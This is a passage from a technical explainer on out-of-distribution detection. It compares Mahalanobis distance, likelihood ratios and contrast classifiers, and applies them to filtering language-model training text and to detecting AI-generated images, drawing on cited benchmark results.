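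A poor covariance estimate mainly hurts detection of near-OOD inputs, because inputs that are far enough away still stand out. In another simulation with 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 training examples in each of two classes, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 50%, while LOF stayed above 80%. This case is extreme because 2,000 examples in total are too few for an invertible covariance matrix. With 10,000 examples per class, the Mahalanobis distance came close to LOF.

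Maciejewski and colleagues compared five methods on embeddings from two real networks and found that none was best in every case. The table gives the AUROC for three of them.

| Target | Test inputs | Plain distance to class mean | Mahalanobis distance | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 98.8% | 100% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 93.0% | 91.1% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 78.2% | 87.2% |
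| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 99.0% | 100% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 75.2% | 81.8% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 65.7% | 73.4% |

The Mahalanobis distance detects noise perfectly, but it is the worst of the three on the near OOD sets, where a distance that ignores the covariance works better.

Results also vary widely between networks. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) connects this to embedding length, which varies so much in some networks that a bell curve fits the embeddings badly. Scaling every embedding to length 1 improved results consistently across 44 networks. But scaling also gives up part of the guarantee, because an embedding that points the same way as a target example but is ten times as long then gets exactly the same score.

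### Likelihoods and house numbers

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested two generative models trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC of their likelihoods.

| Test inputs | PixelCNN++ | VAE |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 7.1% | 21.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.0% | 51.3% |
| Blurred noise | 77.9% | 91.7% |
| Classrooms | 89.0% | 83.0% |
| Uniform noise | 100% | 100% |

PixelCNN++ ranks a house number above a CIFAR-10 photograph in about 93% of pairs, though it was not trained on house numbers. One likely reason is that predictable images get higher likelihoods, and the blurry patches of colour in many house-number pictures are easy to predict. That can't be the whole explanation, because blurred noise is also smooth, yet both models usually rank it below the photographs. A modified VAE score called likelihood regret raised the share of pairs ranked correctly to 87.4% for house numbers, but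 the share was only 14.8% for blurred noise.

Language models have a similar weakness with length. A text of 10 words, each with a probability of 0.1, has a likelihood of 10⁻¹⁰. A text of 200 words, each with a probability of 0.2, has a likelihood of about 10⁻¹⁴⁰, so the longer text scores lower even though each of its words is easier to predict.

Some of these problems would remain even with a better model, because a ranking by density can change with the scale of the inputs. In the earlier brightness example, suppose the density is 2 at a brightness of 0.1 and 0.5 at 0.9. Switching to logarithms multiplies each density by the brightness at that point, giving 0.2 and 0.45, so the brighter value now ranks first. Ranking by density is equivalent to discriminating against uniform noise, and noise that is uniform in brightness is not uniform in log brightness.

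Likelihood scores also depend on the level of detail the model captures. Li and colleagues imagine a target dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common and a model captures the frequency of every breed, it gives each dog a likelihood 100 times lower than it gives each cat. A user who only wants to detect animals other than dogs and cats would need a model of species. The likelihood does not indicate which level of detail is right.

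### Relative Mahalanobis distance

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) split the squared Mahalanobis distance into a sum over directions, using CIFAR-100 as the target and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The 120 directions with the largest variance separated the two sets, but the remaining directions contributed about equally to the distances for both, and their combined contribution obscured the difference.

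Their remedy is to subtract a second distance:

RMD(x) = D²_target(x) − D²_background(x)

The background is a bell curve fitted to all the target data regardless of class, while the target term uses one class at a time. The score is the smallest result over the classes. Apart from a constant and a factor of −2, each result is log p(x) − log q(x), where p is the bell curve for the class and q is the one for the background. The score is therefore still a density ratio, with the background in the role of the contrast data. The two curves have different covariances, so the squared terms don't cancel and the boundary is curved, unlike that of a logistic regression.

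Without pre-training, switching from the plain distance to the relative distance raised the AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and from 53.1% to 69.0% on a set of bacterial DNA sequences. But with a large pre-trained network fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance did slightly better (94.4% against 93.1%). Li and colleagues also found that the relative distance added little or nothing for vision transformers on ImageNet-OOD.

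The subtraction can also hide real differences, because the background's covariance equals the covariance within classes plus the spread of the class means. With ten classes, the means spread out in at most nine directions, so in a suitably rescaled embedding of 384 numbers, the two distances are identical in the other 375 directions and cancel exactly. This removes the noise, but an X-ray that differs from the animals only in those directions gets the same score however far away it is. If an archive had no class labels, the two bell curves fitted to it would be identical and everything would score 0, so its owner would have to find a separate background.

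### Distances and a classifier on the same embeddings

In a later paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), Ren, Luo and colleagues compared a separate background with logistic regression. They took a model that writes one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and averaged its internal representation of each article into one embedding. They fitted one bell curve to the embeddings of 10,000 BBC articles and another to those of 10,000 pages of general web text, and trained a logistic regression to tell the two sources apart. The table gives the AUROC.

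| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news | Reddit stories | Forum discussions | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 88.7% | 74.3% | 94.4% | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 65.1% | 79.9% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 99.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 82.8% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Logistic regression | 99.7% | 95.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

All four scores do well on the far OOD inputs in the last three columns. Logistic regression does best on news from other publishers. Plain Mahalanobis distance does worst on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and nearest neighbours does worst on the other news. Neither uses the web text, which is very good contrast data for this test because it probably includes news pages, stories and forum posts. The table has no equivalent of the X-ray.

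The AUROC also doesn't show whether a score ranks unfamiliar texts by their similarity to the training data. The relative Mahalanobis distance placed other news articles between the BBC articles and the dialogues. The logistic regression separated both news and dialogues from the BBC articles, but gave them largely overlapping scores that didn't show which was closer. The intermediate position of the news articles was useful because it matched how people rated the model's summaries, with averages of 0.70 out of 1 for BBC articles, 0.62 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, and 0.38 for chat dialogues.

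For a translation model, the two scores were more evenly matched. Logistic regression was better on news and noisy Reddit comments, while the relative distance was better on medical, software and subtitle text. Both failed on legal text, with AUROCs of 48.5% and 38.9%. Legal text shared more vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did, and the model translated it best, so accepting it was arguably correct. Replacing the background with sentences from another web collection barely changed the results, but both backgrounds were broad samples of the web, so this was a much smaller change than replacing street scenes with kitchens.

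### Likelihood ratios from language models

The same idea works with whole language models in place of bell curves. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, start with a general pre-trained model and a copy that has had further training on the target texts. Their OOD score is

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x)

A high value means the further training did little to make the text more likely. The base model represents human language in general, so it serves as the contrast distribution and no one has to collect contrast data. Text length and other factors that affect both models' likelihoods largely cancel in the ratio.

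One test used internet newsgroup posts as the target data and sentences from film reviews as OOD inputs. The plain likelihood from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.8%, because the review sentences are much shorter, while the likelihood ratio reached 100%. On near OOD tests, where the OOD inputs were unfamiliar kinds of request to a digital assistant, the ratio raised the AUROC from 91.2% to 99.3% on one dataset and from 82.1% to 91.7% on another. On the second dataset, a Mahalanobis method that used the labels of its 150 request types did better than the ratio, at 98.2%.

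Like any density ratio, this ratio depends on its contrast distribution. Spam text messages often contain deliberate misspellings, which are unlike ordinary language, and on these messages the plain likelihood beat the ratio by 96.0% to 86.6%. When Zhang and colleagues trained the base model further on spam, the ratio reached 100%. The ratio can also rank inputs in the wrong order. For a model specialised in mathematics, the ratio computed on questions alone had an AUROC of 13% for telling general yes-or-no questions from mathematics problems.

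Bitterwolf and colleagues had much less success with a ratio for images. They used published code that trains one PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-10 images with some pixels randomly changed. The AUROC originally reported for this code on house numbers was 93.1%, but they got 12.6%. A PixelCNN++ trained on randomly changed images is a much poorer model of other images than a large language model is of other text.

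### Near and far inputs

In the image results of Bitterwolf and colleagues, classifiers work better on far OOD data and distances work better on near OOD data. This is the opposite of the common view and of the BBC experiment. The table gives FPR95 with CIFAR-10 as the target.

| Test inputs | Mahalanobis distance | Discriminator trained on OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0% | 0% |
| House numbers | 21.0% | 6.2% |
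| Classrooms | 49.0% | 0% |
| Faces | 80.7% | 8.7% |
| Tiny Images | 48.9% | 65.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.2% | 83.8% |

The discriminator wins easily on classrooms and faces, which are far from CIFAR-10 but close to what OpenImages contains. It loses on the two sets that share CIFAR-10's format. In the BBC experiment, the near OOD texts were the ones that resembled the contrast data. So whether the contrast data cover an input predicts the classifier's success better than how far the input is from the target.

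The comparison slightly favours the Mahalanobis detector, because it used OpenImages to tune its settings and CIFAR-10's class labels to compute its distances. The labels may explain most of its advantage on near-OOD data, since an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence does almost as well there.

A distance score works only if the network places unusual inputs far from the target data, and the network can fail to do this even for very unusual inputs. With CIFAR-100 as the target, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 46% of uniform noise images, while the discriminator accepted none. A contrast classifier also depends on its embedding, and it needs contrast data that represent the inputs it will later receive. When the contrast data don't represent those inputs, the classifier can do much worse than a distance score. With house numbers as the target, the discriminator had an AUROC of 38.6%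 on uniform noise, compared with 100% for the Mahalanobis detector.

In a simple example from Li and colleagues, the target is N(0, 1) and the OOD inputs follow N(2, 1). Ranking inputs by their exact target density gives an AUROC of 86%. Ranking them by how far left they lie, as a logistic regression trained on the right contrast data would, gives 92%. But for stray inputs around −10, the density ranking would do better, as in the earlier example with two round clouds.

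## What happens when these scores are used in practice?

Developers of language models use contrast classifiers to choose training text, and this improves their models even though the score measures similarity poorly. Detectors of AI-generated images often use the same kind of classifier, but many fail almost completely on images from new generators.

### Choosing text for language models

A web crawl contains enough text to train a large model, but much of it is spam, menus and advertising, so many developers use a small collection of good text as their target data and keep only the top-scoring documents. Nait Saada and colleagues tested the common belief that this works because the kept documents resemble the good collection.

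Their contrast data came from RedPajama-V2, a crawl of 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). As target data they used six curated sets, two of them combined:

- OpenOrca, 3 million questions with answers from language models;
- OpenHermes and ELI5, 240,000 synthetic instructions and 325,000 explanations from Reddit;
- KnowledgePile, 1 million documents rich in specialist knowledge;
- openwebmath, 6.3 million mathematical web pages;
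- ARC-Easy, 2,250 school science questions.

For each choice of target data, a logistic regression fitted to document embeddings scored the documents in the crawl. Models with 350 million parameters were then trained on various top-scoring fractions of the crawl, each large enough that no text had to be repeated during training.

Stricter filtering generally improved the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy questions. With openwebmath, however, accuracy dipped at the strictest settings, perhaps because the remaining text had become too specialised.

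The researchers also measured how well each model predicted the target data itself. If stricter filtering kept text that was more like the target data, the prediction loss should have fallen steadily. This happened only with ARC-Easy. For the other sets, the loss first fell and then rose again. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the target data worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

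### Why stricter filtering moves away from the target data

The classifier ranks documents by their density ratio, so a document scores high if it is much more common in the target data than on the web. Suppose there are only four kinds of text:

| Kind of text | Target data | Web crawl | Density ratio | Top 28.2% of crawl | Top 3.2% of crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain factual prose | 50% | 25% | 2 | 89% | 0% |
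| Detailed explanations | 30% | 3% | 10 | 11% | 94% |
| Exam questions | 20% | 0.2% | 100 | 1% | 6% |
| Spam and menus | 0% | 71.8% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A mild filter removes the spam, which brings the kept text closer to the target data. A strict filter also removes the factual prose because it is common on the web too, even though it makes up half of the target data.

Nait Saada and colleagues connect this to the loss. If a model reproduced the distribution of its training text exactly, its loss on the target data would be a constant plus the KL divergence from the target data to the kept text. In the example, this divergence is 2.0 nats without a filter and 0.7 with the mild filter. With the strict filter it is infinite, because the kept text has no factual prose. A real model gives every text some probability, so its loss rises but stays finite.

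The divergence grows whenever the kept text lacks part of the target data, even if every kept document would fit well into the target data. The rising loss therefore shows that strict filters leave out much of the target data, but it doesn't show whether they also admit strange documents.

To see which parts the filter removes, the researchers sorted KnowledgePile into ten equal bands by similarity score. As the filter got stricter, loss fell steadily on the highest band and rose sharply on the lowest. The average loss across all ten bands followed the U-shape. The low bands contain the curated documents that look most like ordinary web text, and the filter discards web documents of the same kind.

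The high-scoring bands of KnowledgePile had embeddings closer to those of ARC-Easy. When the researchers further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the highest band alone, it improved on ARC-Easy. The same amount of training on all of KnowledgePile did not help. Nait Saada and colleagues suggest that curated documents resembling the web are often worse, because the web contains so much noise. However, no single target set was best on every benchmark, so what the filter favours depends on the collection the developer starts from.

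### Filtering and importance sampling

A developer who wants text resembling the target data can use importance sampling, which draws documents at random with probability proportional to their density ratio, instead of keeping everything above a cut-off. In the example, factual prose makes up 25% of the crawl and has a ratio of 2, so its weight is 0.25 · 2 = 0.5. Explanations get 0.03 · 10 = 0.3 and exam questions get 0.002 · 100 = 0.2. These weights equal the shares of each type in the target data.

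Nait Saada and colleagues compared their classifier-based filter with CRISP, a form of importance sampling that sorts the crawl into thousands of clusters of similar documents and samples from them to match the target data. Models trained on CRISP's samples predicted the target data better. When the target data were ARC-Easy, those models also answered more ARC-Easy questions correctly. But when the target data were OpenOrca, the classifier's filter gave higher accuracy, despite its worse match to OpenOrca.

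In another experiment, a classifier trained with OpenOrca as its target data selected the top 20% of the crawl, which was a large enough set to train a model on directly. A second classifier, trained with that 20% as its target data, then selected the top 1% of the documents. A model trained on the 1% reached an accuracy of 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the 20%. The paper concludes that filtering can beat training on the good data itself. But the "good data" here were filtered web pages, so the gain may come from stricter filtering alone. The experiment doesn't show that the filtered data would beat an equally large collection chosen by hand.

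### Why the filter tolerates bad scores

Filtering only requires the scores to be right for most documents, but a user who reads them as similarity needs each one to be right. When a filter is used, the documents being scored all come from the same crawl as the contrast data, so few are far from both training datasets.

When a classifier is used to filter a large web crawl, some documents will be unlike anything in its training data. Suppose the contrast data are 100,000 web documents, and one web document in a million is a log file in an obscure format. The contrast data have only about a 10% chance of including even one such file, so the classifier's scores for these files are largely accidental. If they all get top scores and the filter keeps 1% of the crawl, they make up one in 10,000 kept documents, which hardly matters. But if a thousand equally rare kinds of file also got top scores,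 they would make up a tenth of the kept documents, and a stricter filter would increase that share.

The highest-scoring documents seem to be less useful for training than their ranking implies. Nait Saada and colleagues scored the crawl using OpenOrca as the target data, split it into separate score bands, and trained a model on each. Models trained on some of the middle bands predicted the top 5% of documents better than a model trained on that top 5% did, possibly because the middle bands are more varied. They recommend using such filters to remove bad text at scale rather than to extract a tiny "golden" subset.

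Results from Turki and colleagues support the same conclusion. Keeping 15% of the pages instead of the usual 10%, with a classifier trained on many languages, raised a French model's average accuracy from 40.6% to 42.1%. That 1.5-point gain is larger than the 0.8-point change that a different random sample could cause in the French results. For Spanish, the gain was only 0.4 points.

### Changing the contrast text

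The choice of contrast data affects text filters too. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than most web pages, and Nait Saada and colleagues' classifier learned to give short documents high scores. The bias remained when the researchers selected OpenOrca documents by length, and disappeared only when they matched the lengths of the contrast documents instead.

*Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used contrast text from many sources, including five English and eight Chinese collections, and reports that this variety helped the classifier generalise. The MiniCPM4 developers reported the same benefit for their own filter, but the two projects are closely related, so this is not independent confirmation.

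Judging a filter normally means training a language model from scratch on the text it keeps, which takes about 1,200 hours of processor time for a small model. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 110 hours by taking a nearly finished model and mixing the filtered text into the last part of its training, which let them test more variations. Training the classifier on its own selections helped the first time, but further rounds did not help and sometimes made results worse. Keeping only the documents that several classifiers accepted gave consistently better results. This may be because an odd document can get a high score from one classifier by chance but is less likely to get one from all of them.

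A filter can work in a language absent from its training data. Turki and colleagues trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to filter French pages. Its ranking of the pages closely matched that of a classifier trained on French, with a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order. A language model trained on the pages it selected averaged 41.5% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for one trained on the French classifier's selection, a difference that could be due to chance.

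The researchers hoped to find a general signal of quality, but they acknowledge that the classifier may have learned formatting that the curated sets share across languages, such as the layout of Wikipedia articles. This may not matter to a developer, as long as pages with that formatting are good training text, but it would mislead someone who wanted to measure similarity in content.

### Detecting generated images

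An image detector can use photographs as target data and generated images as contrast data, so that a high score means "real". New image generators keep appearing, and earlier detectors were not trained on their output.

Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, studied a well-known detector of this type. Its developers had trained a neural network on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), then the leading kind of image generator. The detector worked fairly well on images from other GANs. In tests on diffusion models, which build up a picture by removing noise step by step, it correctly classified over 99% of the photographs but classified 88% to 97% of the generated images as real, depending on the diffusion model.

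Ojha and colleagues attribute this to a regular pattern that GANs leave in the fine detail of an image. Spotting that pattern is enough to separate the two classes in the training data, so the network doesn't need to learn what photographs have in common. Diffusion models don't leave the same pattern, so the network classifies their images as real. The researchers call the real class a "sink" because it takes in everything that lacks the GAN pattern. The classifier trained against house numbers behaved similarly, giving high scores to images without digits.

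A second detector further supports the explanation. It was trained on images from a generator called CycleGAN and examined the frequencies in each image, where the GAN pattern shows up as a grid. It caught every image from CycleGAN and from StarGAN, which leaves a very similar grid. On each of the other 17 test sets, it caught at most 4% of the generated images.

### Classifying by the nearest image

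Ojha and colleagues instead embedded the same photographs and ProGAN images using CLIP, a network already trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, without training it further. A new image gets the label of its nearest neighbour among these embeddings, or the majority label of several near neighbours. Because CLIP wasn't trained to distinguish photographs from ProGAN images, its embeddings still contain features that such training would have discarded.

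The table shows the share of photographs and generated images that each method labelled correctly, with nine neighbours for the second method.

| Source of generated images | Trained network: photographs | Trained network: generated | Neighbours: photographs | Neighbours: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.6% | 62.9% | 87.2% | 99.8% |
| Latent diffusion | 99.6% | 3.1% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
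| Guided diffusion | 99.1% | 4.7% | 93.3% | 48.8% |
| DALL-E mini | 99.6% | 4.9% | 92.4% | 70.6% |
| SAN, which sharpens photographs | 100% | 0% | 95.0% | 27.0% |

On images from the unfamiliar diffusion models and DALL-E mini, the neighbour method was right 82% to 84% of the time, compared with 53% to 58% for trained networks, but it mislabels more photographs. It also still labels about half of the guided-diffusion images as real, so it reduces the tendency to classify unfamiliar generated images as real but doesn't eliminate it.

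The gain comes more from the embedding than from the use of distance. A linear classifier trained with the logistic loss on the same CLIP embeddings reached about 82% accuracy on the same unfamiliar generators. But retraining the whole CLIP network to tell photographs from ProGAN images lowered accuracy on those generators to 51–53%.

### Moving the threshold

If a detector calls too many generated images real, its user could simply raise the threshold for "real". Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, give a theoretical argument for this. Write p for the density of photographs, g for that of the old generator's images and g′ for that of the new one's. With equally common classes, the ideal logit changes from log p/g to

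log p(x)/g′(x) = log p(x)/g(x) − log g′(x)/g(x)

Yang and colleagues assume that the last term is roughly the same for all images from the new generator. Subtracting one number from every logit would then correct the detector, and a small sample of new images, even unlabelled, is enough to estimate it.

Taken literally, the assumption is very strong. If g′ is a constant multiple of g wherever the new generator's images occur, then the old generator could have produced all of those images. This might be nearly true of two similar GANs, but it is hardly true of a GAN and a diffusion model.

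Shifting the threshold also leaves the ranking unchanged, so it cannot help when the scores of photographs and generated images are thoroughly mixed. Ojha and colleagues had tested the best case by using each test set's labels to choose its ideal threshold. This raised the ProGAN detector's accuracy on latent diffusion images from about 51% to 63%, far short of the neighbour method. The correction takes little effort and is worth trying, but only where the ranking is still good.

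### Detectors and the newest generators

Image generators have kept changing. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 126,600 images made by 26 generators from 2025 and 2026, matched them with photographs of similar subjects, and tested 15 published detectors. Eleven detected fewer than 10% of the generated images. The CLIP-based linear classifier of Ojha and colleagues did little better than chance.

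Image format may account for some of these failures. In many older training sets, the photographs were JPEGs and the generated images were PNGs, so a detector could learn to treat signs of JPEG compression as evidence that an image is real. Ding and colleagues saved every image as a JPEG, so such a detector would classify them all as real.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, measured how much detectors depend on file format. They made four versions of each of 7,200 images, including a JPEG, a WebP file and a simulation of three reposts on social media. They then tested detectors on every combination of formats for real and generated images. NPR, a detector that examines relations between neighbouring pixels, had an AUROC of 13% with the least favourable combination, which means it usually ranked generated images as more real than photographs. Results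 for eight of the ten trained detectors changed substantially when real and generated images swapped formats.

Ding and colleagues next retrained the detectors on 12,660 of their own images and tested them on the rest, and on DailyBench, a separate collection of photographs and generated images. Each cell gives the share of photographs labelled correctly, followed by the share of generated images labelled correctly.

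| Detector | AIGI-26, original | AIGI-26, retrained | DailyBench, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on CLIP | 55%, 51% | 78%, 79% | 14%, 92% |
| AIDE | 99%, 0.1% | 86%, 88% | 21%, 84% |
| LTD | 96%, 4% | 76%, 98% | 10%, 94% |
| NPR | 98%, 5% | 71%, 70% | 77%, 49% |
| MAFDNet, their own | – | 90%, 87% | 74%, 65% |

Retraining solved much of the original problem, but on DailyBench many detectors now made the opposite error and labeled real photographs as generated. LTD did this to nine out of ten photographs. This may be because the training data, AIGI-26, covered 26 generators but took all its photographs from one collection, selected for attractive pictures. Three of DailyBench's seven generators also appear in AIGI-26, and two more are closely related to generators that do, so the photographs were probably less familiar to the detectors than the generated images. Detectors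 can default to either class on unfamiliar images, depending on which features separated the two classes in the training data.

### Detection without generated training images

To avoid training on generated images, Xu and colleagues use networks that embed both images and text. They subtract the embedding of "a real image" from that of "an AI-generated image" to get a list of weights w. An image with embedding x gets the linear score w·x, whose direction comes from language rather than from contrast data. Here a high score means "generated".

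This gave a mean AUROC of only 56% over 24 test sets with CLIP, but 96% with a newer network, higher than any of the 11 trained detectors in the comparison. The newer networks were probably trained on many generated images, so they may have learned what such images look like without anyone labelling them for this purpose.

The score from the simple direction also depended on things other than authenticity. For example, 3D renderings made by people with graphics software scored 3.6 standard deviations higher than real photographs. The full method, SaySee, therefore averages over many pairs of descriptions that name the same kind of picture, such as "an AI-generated painting of an animal" and "a painting of an animal made by a human artist". It also uses real images to estimate how much each file format shifts the score, and subtracts that shift.

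On eight collections of recent generated images, SaySee had a mean AUROC of 96.3%, compared with 90.0% for the best existing detector. An ordinary linear classifier on the same new embeddings reached 90.6%, even though all the generated images it was trained on came from a single older generator. So a better embedding also helps contrast classifiers a great deal.

Scores that rank images well can still give poor classifications at a fixed threshold. SaySee uses such a threshold, which Xu and colleagues chose with the help of 5,000 generated images. On one of the recent collections, its AUROC was 87.5%, but its accuracy averaged over the two classes was only 59%. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is limited by what the underlying network has learned, so it could miss images from a future generator with very different output.

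### Who bears the cost of an error

In text filtering, documents far from both datasets are unusual ones that the sample of contrast text happened to miss. The filter may accept some that are useless for training and reject some that might have been useful. The harm falls mostly on the developer, who can measure it by training a small model on the filtered text. A systematic bias, such as a preference for short documents, does more harm than a few misjudged documents because it affects the whole selection.

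Image detectors often have to score unfamiliar inputs, namely the output of new generators and photographs from new sources, and people act on the score of each individual image. If a detector classifies an unfamiliar generated image as real, the fake harms the people it deceives or depicts. Classifying an unfamiliar photograph as generated harms the photographer, and the same error can harm an artist whose 3D rendering is flagged.

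Generated images may also be rare among those a detector checks, which raises the share of its accusations that are false. Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 pictures, ten of them generated, and the retrained LTD performs as it did on DailyBench. It would flag about nine of the ten generated pictures and about 890 of the 990 photographs, so about 99% of its accusations would be false. The original AIDE would make about seven false accusations but would probably miss all ten generated pictures. The newspaper might not discover those misses for a long time, since nobody has a reason to recheck a picture that the detector passed.
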